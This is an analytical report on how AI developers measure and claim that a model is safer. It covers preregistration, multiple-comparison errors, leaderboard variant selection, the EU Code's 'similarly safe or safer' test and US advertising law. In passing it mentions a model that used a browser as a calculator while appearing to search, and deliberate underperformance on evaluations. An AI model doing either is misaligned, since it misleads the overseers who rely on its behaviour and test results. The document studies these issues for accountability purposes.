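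Other evidence is mixed. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration*, a study of 486 trials, found that 89% of the unregistered trials with a testable primary outcome reported favourable findings, compared with 64% of the registered ones. But the 89% comes from only 35 trials, which may have been worse in other ways. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs favoured the new drug at least as often as unregistered ones, possibly because companies registered the trials they expected to go well.

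Registration also achieves little if nobody compares the plan with the published paper. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. The trials correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and they added 365 new outcomes without declaring them as new. Even though the team counted declared changes as correct, 58 of the 67 trials needed a correction. The team wrote to the journals about all 58, and 23 of the letters were published. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received from the team, although both had endorsed the reporting rules that the trials had broken.

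### Seven choices in an AI comparison

A developer comparing two models has at least as much freedom over the test as a drug company has over a trial. It chooses the benchmark, the checkpoint (the saved version of its model), the prompt format, the number of attempts, the judge, the rival model and the rival's settings. Earlier examples showed that changing the judge can reverse which model looks safer, and that GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Fable 5.2 on ARC-AGI-3 depends on the setup.

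Prompt format can also change which model ranks as safer. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form, and their measured safety differed by roughly 5 to 20 percentage points on most of the tests. On questions about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), GPT-5.2 scored best in multiple-choice form and Claude Opus 4.6 in open-ended form, so each model's developer could have truthfully reported that its own model came first. The two formats also used different scoring methods, so the gap reflects the whole procedure, not just the wording.

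With two reasonable options for each of the seven choices, there are 128 possible comparisons. If the models were equally safe and none of the choices favoured either, an average of about three comparisons would still show a significant advantage for the new model at the 2.5% level. A human trial costs too much to run 128 ways, but Vaccaro (2026) points out in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that running another version of an AI experiment takes seconds, costs pennies and usually goes unreported in the published paper. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the opposite effect.

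### Testing 27 variants and publishing one

The best-documented case of this in AI concerns popularity rather than safety. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each model's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there shortly before releasing Llama 4. The site published scores only for models that companies later released, so a company could try many variants and keep the one that did best.

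Every score depends partly on luck, and the highest of several scores is likely to be a lucky one. To measure this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a small model from the AI company Cohere. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap between them was ordinary noise. It also dismissed the paper's simulation of how much private testing could raise a score, because the researchers had chosen the spread between variants themselves. (The paper also reports the simulation's results inconsistently, giving about 50 points from 20 variants in one place and about 100 points from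 10 in another.) LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrank to nothing as new votes came in. It added that any company could test privately, and that helping companies find their best model is good.

Picking the highest of several noisy scores produces the bias, although LMArena is right about the simulation and about the noise. The identical copies had intervals of roughly ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical models would score about 22 points too high on average. More votes would reduce the bias, which helps explain LMArena's lower figure. When the variants really differ, part of the gain from choosing among them is real, because the company may release a better model.

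Fresh votes are a good remedy, and the site now relies on them. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), companies may still test several private variants, but a score stays "preliminary" until the released model has enough new votes. For early releases, the company must also confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Llama 4 is an example of why this matters. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The policy doesn't require companies to disclose how many variants they tried.

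A developer could get the same kind of false improvement in safety. Suppose it has ten checkpoints that all truly fail on 2% of harmful requests, and it tests each on a separate set of 2,000. The average checkpoint would fail 40 times, but the best of the ten would fail only about 31 times. That difference is nearly as large as the one in the running example, where the old model failed 40 times and the new one 30, even though all ten checkpoints are equally safe. The difference would be smaller if all ten answered the same prompts, because they would share some of the luck. The developer can avoid the problem by using one set of prompts to choose a checkpoint and another to support its safety claim.

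### Ten categories and one lucky result

Suppose a developer tests two equally safe models in ten harm categories and will announce any category in which the new one is significantly better. Each test has a 2.5% chance of a false success. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.975¹⁰ = 22%

If two equally safe models are compared in 16 categories, the number of policy areas in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, there is a 33% chance that the newer model will appear significantly safer in at least one. This assumes independent two-sided tests at the 5% level. The newer model is equally likely to appear significantly less safe in at least one category, so a developer that reports every category will often report a regression that is due only to chance.

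The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 2.5% by the number of tests. Each category then has to pass at the 0.25% level, which takes about 70% more prompts for 80% power. Holm's method, a slightly more powerful version, relaxes the threshold after each test that passes. When Brom and Weigang applied it to 24 comparisons of two rules for deciding which cases a model may handle alone, none of the apparent gains remained statistically significant. A good reason to choose a single primary endpoint is that it needs no correction.

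A stricter rule could require a model to be no worse on every endpoint, and better on at least one, before anyone claims it is safer overall. This would stop a developer from advertising an improvement in one category while another got worse. The table shows how often a model exactly as safe as the old one would pass each version of the rule by chance, assuming each non-inferiority test has 90% power.

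| Rule for ten independent endpoints | Chance that an equally safe model passes |
|---|---|
| Better on at least one | 22% |
| Better on at least one, with Bonferroni's correction | 2.5% |
| No worse on all ten and better on at least one | 9% |
| No worse on all ten and better on at least one, with the correction | 1% |

The correction is still needed because the 9% would rise towards 22% as the tests got larger. Only the "better" half of the rule needs it, because a model has to pass all ten non-inferiority tests and running more of them gives it no extra chances to pass.

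The stricter rule has a high cost in power. A model that is truly as safe as the old one has a 90% chance of passing each non-inferiority test, but its chance of passing all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The developer would fail to show "no worse" about two times in three, although it was true. (The chance would be higher if the errors in different categories tended to go in the same direction.)

Larger tests can fix this. For an 80% chance of passing all ten, each test needs about 98% power, which takes 50% more prompts than 90% power. With a margin of 0.5 points and the failure rates from the running example, that means about 9,500 prompts per category, or 95,000 in total. If the new model were half a point safer in every category, about 24,000 in total would be enough. A large developer could run automated tests of that size, but writing that many independent prompts would be hard. The developer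 could use fewer prompts by applying the rule only to the most serious harms, as long as it chose them beforehand.

### What a registered plan would contain

Vaccaro proposes a template for registering AI experiments, as does *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026). Neither template is meant for safety claims, but most of their requirements apply to them too. A plan for comparing two models could look like this:

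| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim, word for word | "Model B gives harmful answers less often than model A" |
| Models | Exact version of each, with the same system prompt, safeguards and number of attempts |
| Primary endpoint | Violation rate on single harmful requests, with ten categories weighted equally |
| Secondary endpoints | Over-refusal rate, then the violation rate in each category |
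| Margin | Over-refusal may rise by at most 0.1 points |
| Prompts | 4,700 new harmful requests with no paraphrases, and a separate set of harmless ones large enough for the margin |
| Judge | A named model with fixed instructions; people recheck every flagged answer and a random sample of the rest |
| Analysis | Paired difference with a 95% interval; Holm's method for the categories |
| Missing answers | One rerun, then count as a violation |
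| Stopping rule | No extra prompts after anyone has seen a result |
| History | Every checkpoint, set of prompts and judge already tried |

The last row matters more in AI than in medicine. Vaccaro notes that trying fifteen prompts before settling on one is not necessarily wrong, but readers need to know, because the developer may have kept the one that produced the expected result.

Thomas and colleagues identify a bigger weakness. Registration works in medicine because the data don't exist yet, but anyone can run an existing AI model privately, find a favourable setup and then register it. They suggest registering the plan and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. To test this, they tried 11 setups on 20 models, using tasks with a known answer, such as asking models whether AI wrote peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In about 73% of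 cases where a setup produced a false finding on one model, it did not produce one on the next model released. In their own preregistered test, 6 of 7 misleading setups did not produce a false finding on the next model.

A developer could do something similar by registering its plan before training the final version of its model. This would be weaker protection than Thomas and colleagues had, because the developer controls the training and could keep adjusting the model until it passed. Testing the model on prompts the training team has never seen would help prevent that.

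### Evaluations that registered a plan

Gringras calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation, but there are now a few examples, including Gringras's own study of whether scaffolds, the software that turns a model into an agent, change the model's safety scores. Before collecting data, Gringras set an equivalence margin of 2 points either way and listed 29 choices that could affect the analysis. Two of the three scaffolds stayed within the margin on average, while the third lowered measured safety by 7.3 points. A table in the paper lists departures from the plan, including an extra model and a different statistical method. Gringras also found that the registered sycophancy questions didn't measure sycophancy, so he added new ones in a dated addendum and kept the old ones as a control.

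Departures from a registered plan can be serious. The plan for *IatroBench* (2026), a test of whether models leave out medical information, was to apply structured scoring to every response in the main run, but the researchers applied it to only 245 of 3,600. The plan also called for no system prompt, but they used one. Readers can allow for these changes because the paper lists them beside the original plan.

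The example closest to a developer's safety claim comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed real ChatGPT conversations using the unreleased GPT-5.4 and used its answers to forecast how often the model would misbehave in each of 20 ways. They registered their forecasts before the release in March 2026. In April they improved the method and registered new forecasts, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

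The main hypothesis was that these forecasts would beat the simple forecast that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. On average they didn't, although they did better in 11 of the 20 categories. The second hypothesis, that they would beat forecasts based on OpenAI's usual difficult prompts, looked well supported (*p* = 0.006) until the team corrected an error that it found after seeing the outcomes. The correction raised *p* to 0.047. Williams and colleagues say that this result should no longer count as confirmatory. The largest miss was for a behavior in which the model used the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. The team predicted it in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers, but it occurred in 35.2.

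The paper's abstract reports the advantage over the difficult prompts, but the failure of the main hypothesis appears only later. The paper also reports that the forecasts beat the simple one in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed most. This is useful, but nobody could have identified those categories before the release. Because the plan is public, readers can tell which result the team had chosen in advance as the main test of its method.

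None of these studies registered a claim that one company's model is safer than another's.

### Deadlines, red teams and leaks

Developers could prepare most of the plan months before a release, because they reuse many tests from one release to the next. This answers the objection that they don't have time for it between finishing a model and releasing it. A company that has time to run 95,000 prompts can also write down beforehand what it will do with the answers. Developers can still amend the plan late, as OpenAI did, provided that they date the change and nobody has seen the results.

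Red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, is harder to plan because a good red team follows up whatever looks promising, and a fixed script would make it less effective. Exploration should therefore be kept separate from confirmation. The team first explores freely and reports any serious failure it finds. If the developer then wants to claim that the new model resists attacks better, it freezes a set of attacks and runs them on both models with new requests. The plan has to state where the attacks came from. If the team developed them against the old model, they may work less well on the new one simply because nobody adapted them to it.

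Publishing a plan could also reveal the test prompts, which attackers could learn from and developers could train on. To avoid this, the developer can publish the plan without the prompts, along with a cryptographic hash of the full version. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the code, and nobody can practically reconstruct a long file from its hash. When the developer later shows the full plan to an auditor, the auditor can compute the hash again to check that the plan is the original.

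Even with a hash, a developer can seal ten different plans and open only the one that fits the results. To prevent that, the developer has to either list every sealed plan in a public register and eventually account for all of them, or leave them with an outside auditor. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) used a simpler method, committing its prompts and pass criteria to a version-control system before collecting data, so that any later change would show in the history. This works if outsiders have an early copy of the history, because the system's owner can rewrite the original.

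### Saying in advance what would cross a threshold

Developers also decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, often without saying beforehand what result would lead them to that conclusion. Mowshowitz made this complaint about Anthropic's biology tests of Mythos 5.2, in which expert teams worked with the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided the model hadn't crossed its higher threshold.

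Mowshowitz worries that a series of modest increases could hide the point at which the danger really changes. Unless a developer fixes a number in advance, it can judge each increase too small to matter, even if the total increase since the first model is large.

The best argument against setting a threshold score in advance is that nobody knows which score corresponds to real danger. Any number would be partly arbitrary, and a rigid rule could force a decision based on a flawed test. A developer could still register a provisional number, such as a feasibility score of 5, and keep the right to override it. If a model reached 5 and the developer decided it was still below the threshold, the developer would have to publish its reasons.

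## What is the EU's test for a "similarly safe or safer" model?

Under the European Union's test, a developer that shows its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model gets lighter oversight. The test is in Appendix 2 of the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). It works much like a non-inferiority test, but without a numerical margin.

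### Who signs the Code, and why

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones, which could harm public health, security or society on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Code, drafted by independent experts, describes one way to meet these duties. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, appointed the experts.

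Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must find another way to show that they meet them. The Commission's enforcement for signatories focuses on whether they follow the Code, which makes compliance cheaper and more predictable, but following the Code doesn't conclusively prove that a company has complied with the Act.

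### Choosing the reference model

A model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" separately for each systemic risk, so it could qualify for cyberattacks but not for loss of control. Every signatory has to assess at least four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

A "safe reference model" has to meet three requirements:

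- It went on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received the report.
- The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models, and for any others on which it has all the information a full assessment would need, including the model's parameters.
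- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

Few companies have that much information about a rival's model, so most reference models will be the developer's own. The status therefore usually can't support a claim that a model is safer than a competitor's.

The developer can compare a new model with any of its own models that qualify. It has an incentive to choose the most capable one, because the new model can then score higher and still pass. For example, Claude Sonnet 5's higher alignment risk would make it hard to call "similarly safe" to earlier Sonnet models, but a comparison with a stronger Opus model might have turned out differently. The status means that a model adds no material risk beyond what was already accepted for another model, which could be the riskiest one the developer sells. That's a reasonable basis for deciding how much oversight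 a model needs, but most readers would understand "similarly safe" differently in an advertisement.

### The three conditions

To count as similarly safe or safer, the new model has to meet conditions on scenarios, benchmarks and known differences:

1. **Scenarios.** The developer doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. **Benchmarks.** On relevant "light-weight" benchmarks, the new model's scores are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
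3. **Known differences.** The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies, safeguards or affordances (what a model's setting allows it to do, such as use tools) that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. It also has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

When judging the benchmarks and the known differences, the developer has to allow for uncertainty with a "sufficiently wide safety margin".

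OpenAI's gpt-oss shows why benchmarks alone aren't enough. It was less capable than the closed model o3, but users can train away its refusals, which they couldn't do with o3. A developer comparing two such models would have trouble meeting both the condition on scenarios and the one on known differences, however low the new model's benchmark scores were.

Copies of the Code differ here. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, benchmarks must measure both general and risk-specific capabilities, while the official PDF requires only "relevant" benchmarks. The Institute's copy also omits design and affordances from the list of known differences. Zacherl, one of the Code's vice-chairs, hosts a copy with the same wording, *Code of Practice* (2025), and tells readers that the official PDFs are authoritative. A developer using the web copies could overlook a new model's access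 to more powerful tools, although the general clause about other reasonable grounds should still cover this.

### What the status buys

| Duty | With the status |
|---|---|
| Have independent outsiders evaluate the model (Appendix 3.5) | Not required for that risk |
| Give independent evaluators free access after release (Measure 3.5) | Not required for that risk |
| Update the report on a top model every six months (Measure 7.6) | Not required if the model has the status for every identified risk |
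| Publish a summary of the report, where necessary (Measure 10.2) | Not required |

Losing the outside evaluation matters most. The Code defines an independent evaluator as one that doesn't depend on the developer financially, operationally or for management, and whose conclusions the developer doesn't control. Payment alone probably doesn't count as dependence, since the Code also expects developers to give evaluators the resources they need, but it sets no limit, such as a maximum share of an evaluator's income. Access after release covers the model's reasoning, where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Without this access, outsiders lose one of the best ways to check whether a product that looks safe depends on a fragile filter.

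Measure 10.2 doesn't specify whether a model must qualify as "similarly safe or safer" on every risk before its developer can skip the public summary. It would make little sense to let a developer leave a model's biological weapons risks unpublished when the model qualifies only on manipulation.

The developer still has to assess the model itself, though it needn't repeat earlier work that remains appropriate. It also has to send the AI Office a Model Report on why the risks are acceptable and how both models meet the criteria in Appendix 2. It doesn't need the AI Office's approval before using the status.

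If the reference model loses its own status, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped. That is a long time for a model to go without the main support for its safety case, though other rules partly make up for it. Grounds for updating the new model's report within a reasonable time include a serious incident involving a similar model, and the reference model counts as one. If the developer then finds the risks unacceptable, it has to fix the problem, restrict the model or withdraw it.

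### How much is a "negligible margin of error"?

The benchmark condition needs some allowance for chance. A new model exactly as capable as the reference would score higher on about half of the benchmarks by luck. With ten independent benchmarks and no allowance, it would have about one chance in 1,000 of meeting the condition on all of them.

But the phrase can be read in at least two ways. On a lenient reading, a higher score is acceptable if chance could explain it. On a strict reading, the developer must decide how large an increase would be negligible and then show that the true increase is smaller. Suppose the reference model gets 60% on a hacking benchmark and the developer treats an increase of 2 points as negligible. The table gives the new model's highest passing score relative to the reference model's, using 95% intervals and separate samples.

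| Questions in the benchmark | Lenient reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9.6 points higher | 7.6 points lower |
| 2,000 | 3.0 points higher | 1.0 point lower |
| 20,000 | 1.0 point higher | 1.0 point higher |

On a 200-question benchmark, a model that scored 5 points higher than the reference would pass on the lenient reading and fail by a wide margin on the strict one. The lenient reading also makes smaller tests easier to pass, a fault that non-inferiority testing is designed to correct. The strict reading fits the Code better, because a developer that must allow for measurement error with a wide safety margin should need a lower score when its test is noisier. But the strict reading is hard to satisfy with a "light-weight" benchmark. If the two models were equally capable, the developer would need about 9,400 questions for an 80% chance of showing that the new model is less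 than 2 points more capable than the reference. Pairing the two models' results on each question would reduce that to about 3,900 if their results differed on a fifth of the questions.

The Code's general standard for evaluations, "high scientific and technical rigour", helps a little. Samwald and colleagues exempt some "lighter-touch" tests from it, but it applies to the benchmarks in Appendix 2 because they have to follow Measure 3.2. The standard has three parts. Internal validity means the results are accurate within the test. External validity means they are a good guide to behaviour outside it. Reproducibility means others can get consistent results with the same data and methods.

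The glossary's examples of how to demonstrate internal validity include "large enough sample sizes" and measuring statistical significance and power. The AI Office could cite these to object to a 200-question test, but they are only examples, and the glossary sets no minimum sample size or power. Measuring significance could even encourage the lenient reading, if a developer took "no significant increase" to mean "no increase".

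### Compared with a non-inferiority test

| Element | Non-inferiority trial of a drug | EU test |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | A treatment that earlier trials showed to work | A fully assessed model, or one marketed before 10 July 2025 |
| Endpoint | The outcome the claim is about | Mainly capability scores |
| Margin | A number | "Negligible" |
| Uncertainty | The whole interval must be on the right side of the margin | A "sufficiently wide safety margin" |
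| When the developer fixes the margin | Before seeing the data | No rule in Appendix 2 |
| Who decides | The regulator, before approval | The developer, which reports its reasons |

The least obvious weakness is that the benchmark condition treats lower scores as safer, so it makes sense only for benchmarks on which a high score means more danger. If a new model's harmless response rate rose from 98% to 99%, the condition, read literally, would treat that as a decline in safety. The EU's test therefore accounts for safeguards and tendencies mainly through the known differences between the models. Suppose two models score the same on a biology knowledge benchmark, but the new one helps attackers twice as often. The developer would have to notice the weaker safeguards some other way. It probably would, since it still has to run its own evaluations, but Appendix 2 doesn't limit how much weaker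 the safeguards can be.

A poor setup or deliberate underperformance can also lower the new model's scores and make it look safer. The Code addresses this by requiring state-of-the-art methods for bringing out a model's full abilities in evaluations.

Accepting older models as references without a full assessment could weaken the test, but mainly for smaller models whose abilities are no greater than those of mid-2025 models. When the Code came out, its chairs gave o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market. A flagship model released in late 2026 would score far above those, so its developer couldn't use them as references. Developers of the older models can't put off the work indefinitely either, because the Commission says models marketed before 2 August 2025 must comply with the AI Act by 2 August 2027.

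The Code has another comparative exemption with even less detail. A developer needn't follow its rules on protecting a model from theft if the model's capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This reasoning is sound, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. But the exemption has no benchmarks, margin or allowance for error, and a model that is weaker overall can still be better at one dangerous task.

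### The case for leaving the numbers open

A single numerical margin for all benchmarks would be a mistake, because a two-point difference that may mean nothing on a test of general knowledge could matter a great deal on a test of planning a biological attack. Benchmarks also go out of date quickly, possibly before the AI Office reviews the Code, which it plans to do at least every two years.

For some risks, comparing capabilities is also better than comparing violation rates. An attacker can often get around a model's refusals but can't extract knowledge the model doesn't have. If a new model is less able to help with a biological weapon than a model whose risks are acceptable even without safeguards, its refusals hardly matter. This argument is weaker for loss of control, where a slightly less capable model could be more dangerous if it is more deceptive.

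Lighter treatment also frees scarce experts for other work. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and outside experts could spend that time on a new flagship instead of a smaller version of a model they had already tested. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The chairs wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models could exceed the Act's computing threshold within a few years.

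These are good reasons not to write one number into the Code, but they don't justify letting a developer decide what is negligible after seeing the scores. The AI Office could let developers choose the margin and still expect them to record it, with their reasons, before testing.

### What happened with medical devices

The US has used a similar shortcut for medical devices since 1976. Under section 510(k) of its food and drug law, a company can usually sell a moderate-risk device without a new clinical trial if the FDA finds it "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, it must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the company must show it is as safe and effective as the predicate. Devices sold before the 1976 law could serve as predicates,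 much as models from before July 2025 can serve as references in the EU.

A cleared device can then become the predicate for the next one. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces one artificial hip through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. The FDA had cleared the hip without a clinical trial, and its maker recalled it in 2010 after too many had failed. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, recommended replacing the 510(k) process, partly because equivalence to an older device is little evidence of safety if nobody established that the older device was safe.

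In a 2023 study in *JAMA*, Kadakia and colleagues found that devices with the most serious type of recall were about six times as likely as matched devices to have a predicate with such a recall. This doesn't prove that faults passed from one device to the next, but it is a good reason to check a predicate's record before relying on it. The EU test does require such a check, since a developer can't use a reference model that it has reasonable grounds to think unacceptably risky.

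It is less clear whether the EU test allows long chains of comparisons. A model released after July 2025 can be a reference only if it has gone through the full risk assessment. When a similarly safe model loses its reference, its developer may have to complete the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of that assessment, which suggests that they hadn't been completed before. On that reading, a similarly safe model can't be a reference for the next one, so each chain stops after one comparison. But a developer could argue that an assessment with permitted exemptions is still a full one. The AI Office should rule out that reading, because it would allow the same drift across releases as a series of non-inferiority tests.

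### Has anyone used it?

It is unclear whether any developer has claimed the status, and outsiders may have no way to find out. Developers send their justification to the AI Office in the Model Report, and a developer with the status doesn't have to publish even a summary. The most likely candidates are smaller or cheaper versions of existing models, because a new flagship will normally score higher than its predecessors.

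It is also unclear how the AI Office would treat a weak claim. It gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, including fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, 2026, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Signatories must keep track of their key decisions and provide that information on request, so the AI Office can at least find out which benchmarks a developer chose and what the developer counted as negligible.

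Comparing those decisions across companies will be harder. In *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, the research organisation GovAI finds that providers' biological risk evaluations differ in their methods, baselines and reporting formats. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that providers partly define the key terms of the rules the AI Office is enforcing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make their choices visible without dictating them. For a "similarly safe" model, a developer could start by publishing the name and version of the reference model, the benchmarks, both models' scores and the largest increase it was prepared to ignore.

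## What proof does advertising law require for a comparison?

The EU's test covers what a developer tells the AI Office. If the developer also tells customers that its model is safer than another, advertising law applies. In the United States, an advertiser must have reasonable evidence, which lawyers call substantiation, before making a factual claim. A company that advertises a claim without this evidence breaks the rule even if later tests show that the claim was true.

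The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, derives this rule from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. People who read a factual claim assume the advertiser has grounds for it, so a claim made without grounds misleads them even if it is true.

### The FTC's test for deception

Under a 1983 policy, the FTC has to show that a company's statement, omission or practice was likely to mislead people acting reasonably in the circumstances, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect what they bought or did. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone.

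Companies can also imply claims. A developer that calls its model the best-aligned in the industry probably implies that somebody has compared it with the other leading models. Sayyed (2026) points out in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* that when an implied claim isn't reasonably clear from the advertisement, the FTC needs outside evidence, such as a survey, that consumers infer the claim. Materiality is easier to show, because the FTC normally presumes it for claims about safety.

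The FTC's substantiation policy lists six factors that determine how much evidence a claim needs. The right-hand column shows how each factor applies to a claim that a new model gives fewer harmful answers than a named rival.

| Factor | Applied to the claim |
|---|---|
| Type of claim | Specific, and about safety, which usually calls for more proof |
| Product | A general-purpose system that people also use for medical and legal questions |
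| Consequences if the claim is false | A school or hospital may choose the less safe model |
| Benefits if it is true | Buyers can find the safer model, and developers gain a reason to compete on safety |
| Cost of the evidence | A few thousand prompts per model, far cheaper than a clinical trial |
| What experts consider reasonable | Not yet settled |

The first five factors favour a demanding standard. The sixth gives measurement experts some influence over the law, because even voluntary guidance like NIST's is evidence of what the field considers reasonable. If experts agreed that a comparison needs a confidence interval for the difference, a developer without one would have trouble defending its claim.

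For health, safety and technical claims, the FTC often requires "competent and reliable scientific evidence". In its orders, this generally means tests or studies that qualified people have carried out and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. The standard doesn't set a sample size or number of studies, and a company's own tests can qualify.

### When an advertiser says that tests prove it

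A company's wording can raise the standard of proof it must meet. In training slides, the FTC gives "Tests Prove", "Doctors Recommend" and "Studies Show" as examples of phrases that require an advertiser to have at least the level of support it claims. If a company says something is proven without naming a particular test, its evidence must satisfy scientists in the field.

In the running example of 30 harmful answers against 40, even the paired interval just included zero. A developer that advertised "tests prove our new model is safer" on this evidence would probably lose a legal challenge, since few statisticians would call the result proof. Publishing the two counts with the interval would carry much less legal risk, because the developer would be claiming only what the test found.

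The leading case on how much testing the FTC can demand is *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC* (2015), a ruling about pomegranate juice by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. From 2003 to 2010, POM advertised that studies showed its products could treat, prevent or reduce the risk of heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction (Tushnet, *Pom squad at the DC Circuit*, 2015). The company had spent more than $35 million on research and sponsored over a hundred studies at 42 institutions (FDA Law Blog, *D.C. Circuit Squeezes the Juice Out of POM Wonderful*, 2015), but it lost because many of its advertisements misrepresented the evidence. Public Citizen, a consumer group that supported the FTC in the case, stressed that POM itself had some of the evidence contradicting its claims.

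POM did win on one point. The FTC had barred it from making further claims about treating or preventing disease without at least two randomised, controlled human trials. Crowell & Moring's *The D.C. Circuit's POM Wonderful Decision* explains that the court found the FTC hadn't justified the second trial and changed the order to require at least one, but left open whether two might be appropriate in another case. One of the court's concerns was that requiring too much proof could keep useful, truthful information from consumers.

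A regulator could therefore require a particular kind of test for AI safety claims, but would have to explain why that much testing was necessary. Asking a developer to repeat a comparison on a second, independent set of prompts should be easier to justify than asking for a second clinical trial, because it costs much less.

### Which side do "safest" and "best-aligned" fall on?

Puffery needs no evidence. The law firm Kelley Drye's *Advertising and Marketing Standards* defines it as claims that nobody can prove true or false, or exaggerations that nobody is likely to believe. Sayyed classes AI slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" as puffery.

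"Fewer harmful answers than model X" is a factual claim, because anyone with access to both models can test it. Since it names a rival and implies a measure, the violation rate, the developer has to show a real difference in that rate on a fair set of requests.

"Safest" is harder to classify. It might pass as a boast if it appeared alone on a billboard, but people measure safety and buyers rely on it. The closest recent decision came from the National Advertising Division (NAD), a self-regulatory body of the US advertising industry, and concerned Nanit's claim that its product was the "smartest baby monitor". According to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Smart Baby Monitor Challenged Messages Not Conveyed* (2026), NAD treated this as a claim to be better than competing monitors, found the support inadequate and recommended that Nanit drop it. By the same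 reasoning, "safest" very likely needs proof too.

To support "safest", a developer would have to show that its model is safer than every significant rival, including those that are inconvenient to test. Advertising lawyers distinguish this from a parity claim, such as "no model is safer", which is true even if a rival is equally safe. The two claims correspond to superiority and non-inferiority, so a developer that can show only non-inferiority should make the parity claim and state its margin.

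Whether "best-aligned" is a factual claim depends more on context. Many consumers have no settled idea of what the term means, and Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.5 was "likely" the best-aligned, so the statement sounds like an opinion. The FTC generally leaves honest opinions alone. But an opinion can imply facts, and when a claim appears with test scores, readers will reasonably think the scores support it. In 2000, a federal appeals court similarly held that Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery by itself, but became a factual claim when the company ran it with specific comparisons of its sauce and dough with Pizza Hut's. Pizza Hut still lost the case because it hadn't shown that the claim affected what customers bought.

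OpenAI's description of its protections for teenagers as "industry-leading" could also be a claim that requires proof rather than just a boast. In August 2026, NAD found similar wording unsupported in a company's description of the "capabilities and reliability" of a fall-detection system.

Under the puffery rule, a developer that publishes an exact comparison takes on a legal duty to support it, while one that says only that it cares deeply about safety takes on almost none. This difference may unintentionally encourage companies with cautious lawyers to say less about safety.

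### When a competitor sues

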